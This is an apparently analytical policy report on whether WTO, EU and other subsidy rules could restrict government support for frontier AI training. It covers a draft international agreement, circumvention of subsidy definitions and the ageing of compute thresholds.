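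Export credit depends on exports by design, so any subsidy in it would normally be prohibited. But an annex to the subsidies agreement allows some export credit. It lists a guarantee programme as an export subsidy only if the programme's fees are too low to cover its long-term costs and losses. A loan is not prohibited if it follows the interest-rate rules of the OECD's Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, under which rich countries limit how generous their export loans can be.

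A government might lend $1 billion to a foreign company that buys American AI servers. The Arrangement's minimum interest rate is perhaps 5 per cent, a little above what the government itself pays to borrow. If a bank would charge the company 8 per cent, borrowing at the minimum rate saves it $30 million in the first year, less a fee for the risk. The loan is lawful even though it clearly benefits the company.

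The programme could therefore help pay for frontier training outside the United States, for example by a Gulf developer, without breaking WTO rules. A rival server exporter such as Huawei would have reason to object, but the importing country would not, since it gets cheaper equipment. If the package consists of access to a model, the subsidies agreement doesn't apply.

### A grant for a training run

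The third case is the simplest form of support and the hardest to challenge under trade law. A government gives a developer $200 million towards a frontier training run without requiring exports or the use of domestic chips, so the grant is not prohibited. If the developer then sells access to the model online, foreign competitors may lose customers, but in a market for services rather than goods.

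A complaint becomes possible if the model is built into a product, because indirect support for a good also counts. Suppose the developer puts the model in 10 million phones that sell for $500 each, and phones account for a tenth of the model's use. A tenth of the $200 million grant is $20 million, or 0.4 per cent of the phones' $5 billion in sales. That is below the 1 per cent minimum for a countervailing duty, so officials in an importing country would have to drop the case.

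WTO law thus forbids the Chinese discount for a reason that has little to do with training, permits most of the American finance, and barely restricts the grant. Better enforcement would not change this, because the rules, like EU subsidy control, are meant to protect competitors rather than limit training.

### The fishing precedent

The WTO has one agreement that restricts subsidies because of the harm the subsidised activity does. Members adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies in June 2022, and it took effect on 15 September 2025. It prohibits three kinds of support:

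- subsidies to vessels or operators that have fished illegally, without reporting their catch or outside regulation
- subsidies for fishing stocks that are already overfished, unless the government has measures in place to rebuild them
- subsidies for fishing on the high seas where no international body manages the stocks

A country that complains does not have to show that it lost trade. The WTO relies on coastal states, the states where vessels are registered, and regional fishing bodies to determine who fished illegally and which stocks are overfished. Members must also show "due restraint" in subsidising vessels that fly another country's flag or fish unassessed stocks, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fisheries Subsidies Agreement* (2025).

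Under the WTO's fisheries agreement, governments have to report each subsidy along with the kind of fishing it supports and, as far as they can, the state of the stocks, the size of the fleet and the catch. *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2026) explains that a committee meets at least twice a year to review the reports, which it makes public. Developing countries have a two-year exemption from some bans in their own waters, and those with a tiny share of the world's catch can report every four years instead of every two, according to the news agency BSS.

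The fisheries agreement does not generally ban the most important subsidies, those for fuel, new boats and better engines, which let fleets catch more than the sea can replace. South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) objects that large subsidisers keep their flexibility while poorer members face heavy reporting duties. If members don't adopt comprehensive rules by September 2029, four years after the agreement took effect, the whole agreement ends unless they decide otherwise.

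The clause was meant to pressure governments that wanted to stop halfway. But a government that dislikes the existing bans only has to block the next round to get rid of them. *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* argues that the agreement is largely unenforceable anyway and will have to depend on diplomacy and unilateral measures.

The fishing agreement is a useful legal model for AI because it shows that a subsidy ban can depend on what the recipient does instead of the subsidy's effect on trade. But its timetable is discouraging. The talks took more than 20 years, even though scientists could count fish. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will use 625 times as much compute by the agreement's deadline as it did when the agreement started four years earlier.

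### Farm subsidies and export credit

The WTO's Agreement on Agriculture of 1995 limits subsidies without banning most of them. It sorts support into categories that negotiators named after colours, and each has a rough equivalent for AI:

| Category | Rule for farming | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No limit on support that hardly distorts trade, such as public research | No limit on university computing or research into monitoring chips |
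| Blue | No cap if farmers accept limits on production | No cap if a developer accepts a limit on the size of its training runs |
| Amber | A ceiling on each country's yearly total | A ceiling on data-centre tax breaks and cheap power |

The blue category is the most interesting for safety, because governments could keep supporting AI companies that agreed to stay below a certain scale. Few leading developers would accept that limit, since ordinary support is worth much less to them than a frontier model. The arrangement might suit cloud companies that only serve finished models.

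The amber category has a flaw that AI negotiators would have to avoid. Governments based the ceilings on what each country had spent in the past, and rich countries then cut their totals by 20 per cent. A country that had given $10 billion a year could still give $8 billion, while one that had given almost nothing could give only support worth a small percentage of its farm output. If governments expected the same method for AI, they would have a reason to raise their subsidies before the talks began. Countries also relabelled support. The EU moved much of its farm spending into the green category by paying farmers whether or not they produced anything. That change did reduce the incentive to overproduce, but a government that relabelled a commercial training run as public research would still be subsidising the same training run.

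The export-credit Arrangement is looser and has lasted longer. It is a gentlemen's agreement outside the WTO, started by a group of rich countries in 1978, that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. A government that plans to offer better terms must tell the others, and they may match the offer, which removes most of the advantage. In 2021, the members agreed to stop export credit for coal power plants without carbon capture. Like the fishing agreement, this restricted support based on the harm an activity does, but it took months, while the fishing agreement took decades. But China has never joined the Arrangement, and talks on a wider version that would have included it stopped in 2020.

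### A draft agreement and its weak points

No official proposal for an international agreement on AI training subsidies seems to exist. The sketch below combines these precedents with the definitions that worked best earlier in this report.

| Article | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Large developers that, with their affiliates, have trained a model above 10^25 operations in the past three years or plan to do so |
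| Prohibited support | Grants, guarantees, shares, computing, power and specific tax relief on better than market terms, if they help to pay for chips, data centres or general finance |
| Exemptions | Independent research projects below 10^24 operations, and work on monitoring and evaluation |
| Notification | Support for any data centre that can supply 25 megawatts to AI chips, with its main users, before the government pays |
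| Verification | Outside auditors with access to computing records and public accounts |
| Remedy | Repayment with interest, after binding arbitration |

The scope article would cover all three test cases, whether the developer sold a good or a service. It would cover the Chinese discount if a frontier developer used the data centre, whoever made the chips, and the American export loan if the foreign buyer trained frontier models. But the draft would not cover a ministry that trains a frontier model in its own laboratory, because no company gains an advantage and so there is no subsidy. This gap did not arise in fishing or farming agreements. A strict ban on support could therefore lead governments to train models themselves. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count a state laboratory as a developer and its budget as support, which governments would resist far more than limits on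 tax breaks.

The threshold would also affect countries differently. Chinese developers generally use less compute than American ones, so a threshold of 10^26 might restrict mainly American companies. A threshold of 10^25 would affect the two countries more equally, but developers keep learning to do more with less compute. A committee of experts could revise the figure every year, provided no single government could veto the change.

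Negotiators would probably argue longest over the word "specific" in the article on prohibited support. The American write-off for equipment would stay legal because every business can claim it, however much the largest cloud companies gain from it. China tends to support chosen industries directly, so its negotiators would say, with some justification, that the draft bans the Chinese way of helping AI and permits the American one. Dropping the specificity requirement would make the agreement fairer, but it would also open every country's ordinary tax code to arbitration. A compromise might leave general tax rules alone but require governments to report how much frontier developers gain from them.

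The procedure in the lapsed Article 8 is worth copying for the exemptions. A government had to notify other members of a research programme before it started, they could question it, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute within 120 days. The draft's limit of 10^24 operations is low enough that few frontier runs could qualify for an exemption. But a government could fund a hundred projects under the limit at one company, so the limit should apply to each recipient's yearly total.

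Poorer countries would ask for an exemption. Naidu reports that the WTO's African members already want to revive and enlarge Article 8 so that they can support new industries as rich countries once did. A broad exemption for AI would be risky because a leading developer could put its next data centre in an exempt country and collect the subsidy there. An exemption limited to locally owned companies below the threshold would avoid this. China said in 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in WTO talks, which removes one old obstacle.

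Neither the United States nor China would sign an agreement without an exception for national defence. If each government could interpret that exception for itself, a subsidy for almost any frontier model could qualify, since the same model can write advertisements and help plan a military operation. The exception could be limited to models that the developer does not sell commercially. This would still allow a large military programme, though the developer could not recover the cost from ordinary customers.

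Notification is the weakest part of the present system. Only 44 per cent of WTO members met the latest requirement to report their subsidies, down from 77 per cent in 1995, and those that fail to report face few consequences. An AI agreement could include a presumption that unreported government support is prohibited. The EU has suggested a milder rule for the WTO, which would treat reported subsidies more favourably than unreported ones. A member can already bring another's unreported subsidy to the attention of the WTO's subsidies committee, and rival developers would be well placed to supply the evidence.

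A subsidy agreement would be easier to verify than a limit on training itself. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large runs have to find every one, because a single secret run could be the dangerous one. A subsidy agreement can tolerate some mistakes. If a province hides a $50 million discount, frontier training only becomes slightly cheaper. Auditors would still need developers' records to know which companies had crossed the threshold. Satellite images wouldn't be enough, since even a fairly small site can complete a frontier run. An American company might open its records to an auditor it trusted, but probably not to one appointed by China.

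The last article covers remedies, which have to work fast. The dispute over American energy credits took 22 months from complaint to ruling. WTO remedies also normally apply only to the future, so ending a grant has little effect on a company that has finished training. Repayment with interest, as in EU law, is stricter but still comes too late to stop the training. Arbitration before the government pays would be more useful, which is why the draft requires advance notice.

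The usual penalties have drawbacks. Trade retaliation by a small country would put little pressure on the United States or China. Matching the subsidy, as the export-credit Arrangement allows, protects the rival exporter but doubles the support for training. A levy on the offender's sales of AI services, similar to a countervailing duty on goods, would avoid adding to that support. If a developer received $200 million of illegal support and made a tenth of its sales in Brazil, Brazil could collect up to $20 million from those sales. The levy would not work against a developer that gives its models away instead of selling access to them.

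### Why the major powers might refuse or agree

The current US government would be very unlikely to sign a new agreement. It is expanding export finance to beat China, rejects binding rulings by the Appellate Body, and treats AI as a contest that one country will win. Its complaints about subsidies are about those of other countries. In October 2026 a senior US trade official accused China of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). In the energy case, China's lawyers answered a similar charge by submitting American orders that call for dominance in AI. The panel agreed that such evidence cast doubt on how deeply the United States objects to state intervention.

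China has a different reason to refuse. American companies can pay for frontier training with profits and money raised on a deep stock market. A ban on public support would leave them with hundreds of billions of dollars a year and take away one of the few ways China can compensate for American limits on chip exports. China would want the negotiations to cover at least those limits, and perhaps also the support that American companies give one another. The EU would want its gigafactories exempt.

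Yet the same imbalance gives the United States a reason to agree, because it would give up support that its companies hardly need while China gave up support that matters more. A later American government could see that as a good bargain, especially with state budgets losing billions to data centres. In June, China's vice commerce minister backed talks on restricting industrial subsidies that distort competition, according to Reuters' *China backs talks on fair competition, subsidies, vice commerce minister says*. The offer may be only diplomatic politeness, but testing it would take little effort. Both governments would also save money by ending a subsidy race, provided each believed the other had stopped.

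Having fewer parties would also make an agreement on frontier training easier to reach. The fishing agreement needed the consent of 164 WTO members. An agreement on frontier training could start with the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, which together host nearly all the developers and most of the chips. They could sign it outside the WTO, where any member can block a new agreement, and open it to others later.

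Governments would probably have to begin with something narrow. When the ban on export credit for coal was agreed, many of the governments involved had already stopped lending for coal, so they gave up little. The same may be true today of public guarantees for frontier developers' debts. No major government seems to have openly given one, so a promise not to start would take nothing away from any country's industry. That promise would be much harder to obtain after a government had rescued a developer. It would also cover the kind of support most likely to pay for a training run that would not otherwise happen.

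## Whether definitions can keep pace with new forms of support

A restriction gives governments and companies a reason to look for forms of support it does not cover. They can change the form of the support or send it through another company or country. A developer can also change how it trains so that its work no longer counts as frontier training. All three have happened, though mostly in other industries and not always to avoid a rule.

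Germany supported wind power in the 1990s by making electricity companies buy it at a minimum price. A grant to the wind farms would have needed the European Commission's approval. In 2001 the EU's highest court ruled, in the PreussenElektra case, that this requirement was not state aid, because the electricity companies, not the state, paid the extra cost. The wind farms could earn as much as they would have with a grant.

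In 1998 the US Commerce Department restricted its own power to act against subsidies that cross borders because it did not believe governments would spend their taxpayers' money on production in another country, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Finalizes Major Overhaul of U.S. Trade Remedy Regulations* (2024). China later financed factories across Asia and Africa. The department dropped the restriction in *Regulations Improving and Strengthening the Enforcement of Trade Remedies* (2024).

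Training methods change much faster. *Thomson* (2026) describes a large model built by training an existing one further. The added training took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It used about 88,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $264,000 at $3 an hour. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four other ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and giving a finished model far more computing for each answer. None of the threshold laws it surveys imposes duties on inference.

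A very cheap training method is a smaller problem for subsidy law than for safety law, because a company that can train a model for $264,000 hardly needs a public guarantee. A bigger problem is a developer that spends billions on computing that the law does not count.

### The WTO's closed list

Article 1 of the WTO subsidies agreement lists four kinds of financial contribution, from transfers of money to orders given to private companies. The list is complete because the words "i.e. where" introduce it. Grants, loans and tax credits follow "e.g.", so they are only examples within those categories. The agreement therefore covers a new kind of loan, but not support that fits none of the four categories.

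Bizzotto, Livieratos and colleagues (2021), in *Restructuring the WTO Regulatory Framework on Industrial Subsidies*, proposed deleting the list. They would keep the three requirements of a financial contribution, a benefit and specificity, and attach a detailed list of examples. A government unsure about a measure not among the examples could ask an impartial WTO body for an advance opinion. Their main example of a measure that would be newly covered is the purchase of services, and covering it would close the gap for AI contracts.

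They kept the specificity requirement because almost any economic policy could otherwise count as a subsidy. They also proposed banning some subsidies, such as those for fossil fuels, because of the damage they do. The WTO later banned some fishing subsidies for the same reason.

The proposal leaves "financial contribution" undefined, but it is meant to cover wealth that passes from the public to private companies. A law that protects a developer from lawsuits transfers no public wealth, so the proposal probably still wouldn't cover it. Advance opinions would also have to come within weeks to be useful for AI, and WTO procedures usually take much longer.

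### Chinese money in Egyptian factories

The best-known dispute over cross-border support concerns glass fibre, a material used in wind turbines and cars. Hengshi and Jushi, two companies that belong to a Chinese state-owned group, make it in a zone near the Suez Canal that China and Egypt develop together. Under a 2016 agreement, Egypt provides land, labour and tax breaks, while China provides finance. European producers complained that subsidised imports were hurting them.

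EU law allowed a countervailing duty only against a subsidy from the government of the country that made or exported the goods. Much of the money for the Egyptian goods came from China, so the European Commission borrowed a rule from the law on state responsibility for wrongful acts. Article 11 of a code that a United Nations commission adopted in 2001 treats conduct as a state's own if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. Egypt had welcomed the Chinese finance and helped put it to use, so the Commission treated it as an Egyptian subsidy.

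In 2020 the Commission imposed duties of 13.1 per cent on the two companies. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta delivered on 16 May 2024* (2024), an advisory opinion to the EU's highest court, no WTO member had previously imposed duties on cross-border subsidies.

The companies challenged the duties and lost, first in 2023 and then on appeal. Ćapeta had argued that the EU could act whichever government had paid, because the law's purpose was to offset harmful subsidies. In *Hengshi Egypt Fiberglass Fabrics and Jushi Egypt for Fiberglass Industry v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union chose a narrower reading. When the money comes from another country, the host government must have granted it or allowed the company to benefit from it in practice, and its conduct must have played a "decisive role". Passing a law or giving an authorisation that the company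 needed to get the money could be enough.

Zhou and Crochet (2024), in *Attribution to the State*, argue that the Commission applied Article 11 far too broadly. Crochet represented the two companies in court. Article 11 grew out of cases in which a state adopted someone else's conduct after the fact, as Iran did when it endorsed the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran, whereas Egypt had welcomed the Chinese money before it arrived. They also argue that a state must clearly accept responsibility, and that benefiting from the money is not enough.

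Zhou and Crochet's criticism of Article 11 is convincing, but the court reached its result by interpreting the word "granted" in the EU's own regulation, so their practical objection is more important. Many governments help their companies to invest abroad, and poorer countries try to attract the money. The EU does something similar through Global Gateway, so other countries could use the Commission's reasoning against it. Zhou and Crochet would prefer "non-violation" complaints, in which a WTO member claims that a measure has undermined the benefits it expected from an agreement, even if the measure broke no rule. That would spare ordinary investment deals, but a government that lost such a case would not have to withdraw the subsidy.

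The Commission used the same theory against Chinese finance for a steel producer in Indonesia, arguing that Indonesia had "induced" China to pay. A WTO panel rejected the theory in October 2025. According to *European Union* (2025), by the Indian law firm Economic Laws Practice, the panel held that the list in Article 1 is complete. The list covers a government that directs a private body, but not one that persuades another government. The panel did not decide whether countries may ever impose duties on cross-border subsidies.

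The ruling has changed little. Fourinta (2026), a lawyer at Indonesia's trade ministry, points out in *DS616* that the EU's 21.4 per cent duty still applies, because the EU and Indonesia both appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the appeals. Rubini (2026), in *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties*, thinks the panel also made it possible to use general international law to widen the subsidy rules. Investigators may therefore try another legal theory.

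Data centres could raise the same problem. Suppose a Chinese state bank lends to a data centre in Malaysia below the market rate. The EU court might well find that Malaysia played a decisive role if China lends only after Malaysia has signed a cooperation agreement, but probably not if the bank lends without involving Malaysia's government. Governments could therefore avoid the test by leaving the host country out of the arrangement. Even if the test were met, the EU could not impose a duty if the data centre sold computing time, since that is a service.

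The subsidy rules have another gap when the recipient is abroad. *Lawful Remedy or Illegal Response?* (Crochet and Gustafsson, 2021) explains that a subsidy counts as specific only if it favours companies within the granting authority's own jurisdiction. The host country would also struggle to complain that the subsidy had harmed its industry, because the subsidised company is part of that industry.

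### Other ways to write the rule

A legislature can define support by its effect instead of listing its forms. The definition would then cover any public measure that leaves a company better off. The EU treaty comes close by referring to aid "in any form whatsoever", but it also requires the state to give up resources. In 1993 the EU's highest court considered a German law that let ships on a special register hire foreign crews at lower wages. The court found no state aid, although the shipowners saved money. A test based only on effect would cover that law, but officials would have to estimate what each company's costs would have been without the law, and do the same for thousands of ordinary regulations.

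A general anti-avoidance clause keeps the list but lets officials ignore artificial arrangements. Since 2013 the British tax authority has been able, after consulting an independent panel, to cancel the advantage from a tax arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. This standard protects ordinary taxpayers but lets many clever arrangements survive. A subsidy law could similarly cover any measure whose main purpose was to deliver a forbidden advantage in another form. But officials can nearly always cite another purpose, as the argument over covert bailouts showed. Specific rules, such as the Senate staff's provisions on artificially low prices and orbiting data centres, are more predictable, but each stops only one method.

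Australia described this difficulty when it took part in the Indonesian steel case. Its foreign ministry (DFAT) argued in *Third Party Executive Summary of Australia* (2024) that the WTO's definition of a subsidy has broad protections against circumvention. In *Third party oral statement of Australia* (2024), DFAT also warned against expanding the rules so far that they would catch the common funding arrangements countries use to attract investment.

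Legislators can let a regulator update a numerical threshold. Under *Art 51* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the compute figure without a new law, and it can designate a dangerous model that falls below that figure. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a submission from the Institute for Law & AI to a Californian working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete. They also acknowledge that updates make it harder for companies to plan, and that an agency may extend its powers too far or lack the necessary expertise. Their remedies include fixed review dates, a named body with enough staff and data, and a clause stating the law's purpose, which would limit how far the regulator can move the threshold.

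An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a definition, but it also helps those who want the rule gone. The WTO's exemption for research aid lapsed in this way. If a restriction on AI subsidies expired after five years, its opponents would only have to block its renewal. It would be safer to put the expiry date on the exemptions, so that anyone who wanted to keep one would have to argue for it.

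Compulsory notification can supplement any definition. Since 2004, British law has required the promoters of many tax-avoidance schemes to describe them to the tax authority, usually within five days of offering them. The government can then change the law before a scheme spreads. Notification adds paperwork, and it needs penalties for failing to report, which the WTO's reporting rules largely lack.

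The strictest option is to ban all support except what is on a permitted list, an approach that resembles EU state aid control with its published exemptions. New forms of support, including harmless ones, are forbidden until they are added to the list, and every industry has a reason to lobby for its own entry. The law must still define "support", or even a routine building permit might need to be listed.

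### Certainty and coverage

With a closed list, a government knows in advance what it may do. The WTO panel in the steel case accepted the drawback of this certainty when it noted that some measures economists would call subsidies are not subsidies under the agreement. An open test covers more of these measures, but it also covers a far larger number that nobody meant to restrict.

Suppose a country adopts 1,000 measures affecting business in a year, and 20 of them support frontier training. A closed list covers 12 of the 20, plus five other measures by mistake. An open test covers 18 of the 20, but if it also wrongly covers 5 per cent of the remaining 980, that adds 49 mistakes, which is nearly three-quarters of the 67 measures it covers. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the measures a test is meant to catch are a small share of the total.

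When the United States changed its rules in 2024 to allow investigations of cross-border subsidies, International Trade Insights (2024) wrote that the change created "serious uncertainty" because the Commerce Department had given little guidance on how it would conduct them.

A legislature can avoid most of the mistakes by defining the recipient precisely while leaving the form of support open. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 measures reach a company that trains above the compute threshold, or its landlord, and these include all 20 that matter. The open test would still cover 18 of the 20, but it would wrongly cover only two of the other 40. Officials would also have far fewer measures to study. However, the law would then depend heavily on its definition of a frontier developer.

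### A stress test

The table compares four definitions, each written into a national law that covers services as well as goods. All four apply to companies that have recently trained a model using compute above a set threshold, and to the data centres they lease. The effects test covers any government measure that lowers such a company's costs below those of an ordinary business. The ban forbids the country's public bodies from giving these companies or data centres any advantage that is not open to every business, unless that advantage is on a permitted list.

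| New form of support | WTO closed list | 2021 proposal | Effects test | Ban with permitted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability limits | No | Probably not | Yes, if officials can show a saving | Yes |
| Looser rules for data-centre debt | No | Probably not | Yes, if interest rates fall | Yes |
| Computing vouchers | Yes, as a grant | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless listed |
| Guaranteed power purchases | Yes, if the state overpays | Yes, if the state overpays | Yes, if the developer's power gets cheaper | No, if only the power company benefits |
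| Access to government data | Probably, as a service | Probably | Yes, if officials can value it | Yes, unless everyone has access |
| Training spread over many sites | Depends on how the law counts compute | Same | Same | Same |
| Subsidised data centres abroad | Only the host country's own support | Unclear | Yes, if foreign governments count | No, if a foreign government pays |

The definitions differ most clearly on liability limits. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $20 billion in damages, and a new law caps the amount at $2 billion. The cap saves the developer an average of $180 million a year, and the treasury spends nothing. Neither the closed list nor the 2021 proposal is likely to count the cap as a subsidy, because the cost falls on the victims. The effects test covers it, but officials would have to guess the chance of a payout and defend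 that guess in court. The ban avoids that dispute because it applies to any special advantage, whatever its value.

Looser rules for data-centre debt raise the same issue, but their value is easier to estimate. If an exemption from disclosure rules lowers the interest on $10 billion of bonds by a quarter of a percentage point, the data centre's owner saves $25 million a year. Officials could estimate the reduction by comparing those bonds with similar ones that did not qualify for the exemption, although investors might have other reasons for accepting less interest.

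Computing vouchers are the easiest form of support for a definition to cover if a covered developer receives them, since they replace money it would have spent. They are harder to cover if the government gives them to hospitals that spend them on the developer's models, because officials would have to estimate how much of the vouchers' value reaches the developer.

In a guaranteed power purchase, the government promises to buy a power station's electricity if the data centre does not. In 2013 the WTO's judges treated guaranteed purchases of renewable power in Ontario as purchases of goods, but they could not determine whether the prices gave the producers a benefit. Because such a promise helps the power company first, the ban does not cover it unless the law also covers suppliers, and the effects test requires evidence that the developer pays less. A scheme like Germany's, in which the state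 requires private companies to buy the power, might still fit the WTO list because the government directs a private body.

Government data has no obvious market price. A developer might gain a great deal from a national archive of medical scans that exists nowhere else. The simplest answer is to offer every applicant the same licence, so that no company gains an advantage over the others. People who accept the safety argument may still object, because this would help every frontier developer to train.

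Spreading training over many sites can keep it below a reporting threshold, whatever form the support takes. Four data centres of 24 megawatts would each fall below the 25-megawatt reporting line suggested earlier. With the Blackwell chips assumed there, the four together could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days, or 30 if slow connections between them reduced their speed by a fifth. To cover such a run, a law has to add up a company's compute rather than count each building separately. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for unusual data transfers, but a subsidy law can rely on company records, provided that auditors can check them.

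Subsidised data centres abroad are the hardest to cover. The Indonesian panel based its reasoning on the closed list, so deleting the list, as in the 2021 proposal, would reopen the question without settling it. A country can write "any government" into its effects test, as the EU did in its Foreign Subsidies Regulation. But it cannot forbid another country from paying subsidies, so it would need to penalise companies that accept them. It can directly forbid its own agencies from financing foreign data centres, which would cover American export loans.

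No single approach covers every form of support, but a combination would come close. An effects test limited to frontier developers and their landlords would cover most of them, and a duty to report new support would alert officials to the rest. Advance rulings would restore some certainty for companies. All of these measures still depend on the compute threshold.

### How fast the thresholds aged

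European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By July 2025, before the duties for these models had taken effect, officials and experts already regarded the threshold as outdated, and France and Germany wanted a higher one to relieve their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

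LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. *Beyond Training*, from September, lists the same figure as still in force. The EU had given its regulator the power to update the number, but no formula or deadline for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

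The American threshold also became dated. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used. Less than two years later, Grok 4 used about five times that number. By then President Trump had revoked the order. California kept the threshold in its 2025 law, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

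The order also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal connections. Reaching that speed took about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but it takes only about 40,000 Blackwell chips, or 20,000 if they use 8-bit numbers.

The European training threshold began to cover models well behind the frontier, while the American one missed models at the frontier. A single formula could not correct both errors. A threshold meant to cover only the largest current training runs should rise with them, by a factor of about five a year. One meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability should fall as training becomes more efficient, by a factor of at least three a year according to the estimates Barnett cites.

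| Date | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| December 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A law against wasteful subsidies or market concentration would need the rising threshold, since it concerns the few companies with the largest budgets. A law based on safety would need the falling one, unless models become dangerous only at capabilities well above those of 2023. If the law didn't state its purpose, a regulator could defend either raising or lowering the threshold.

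Proposals for international agreements already differ almost as widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. The thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it would increase by that factor of a thousand in a little over four years. Even a threshold that a regulator raised every January would be too low by a factor of five each December.
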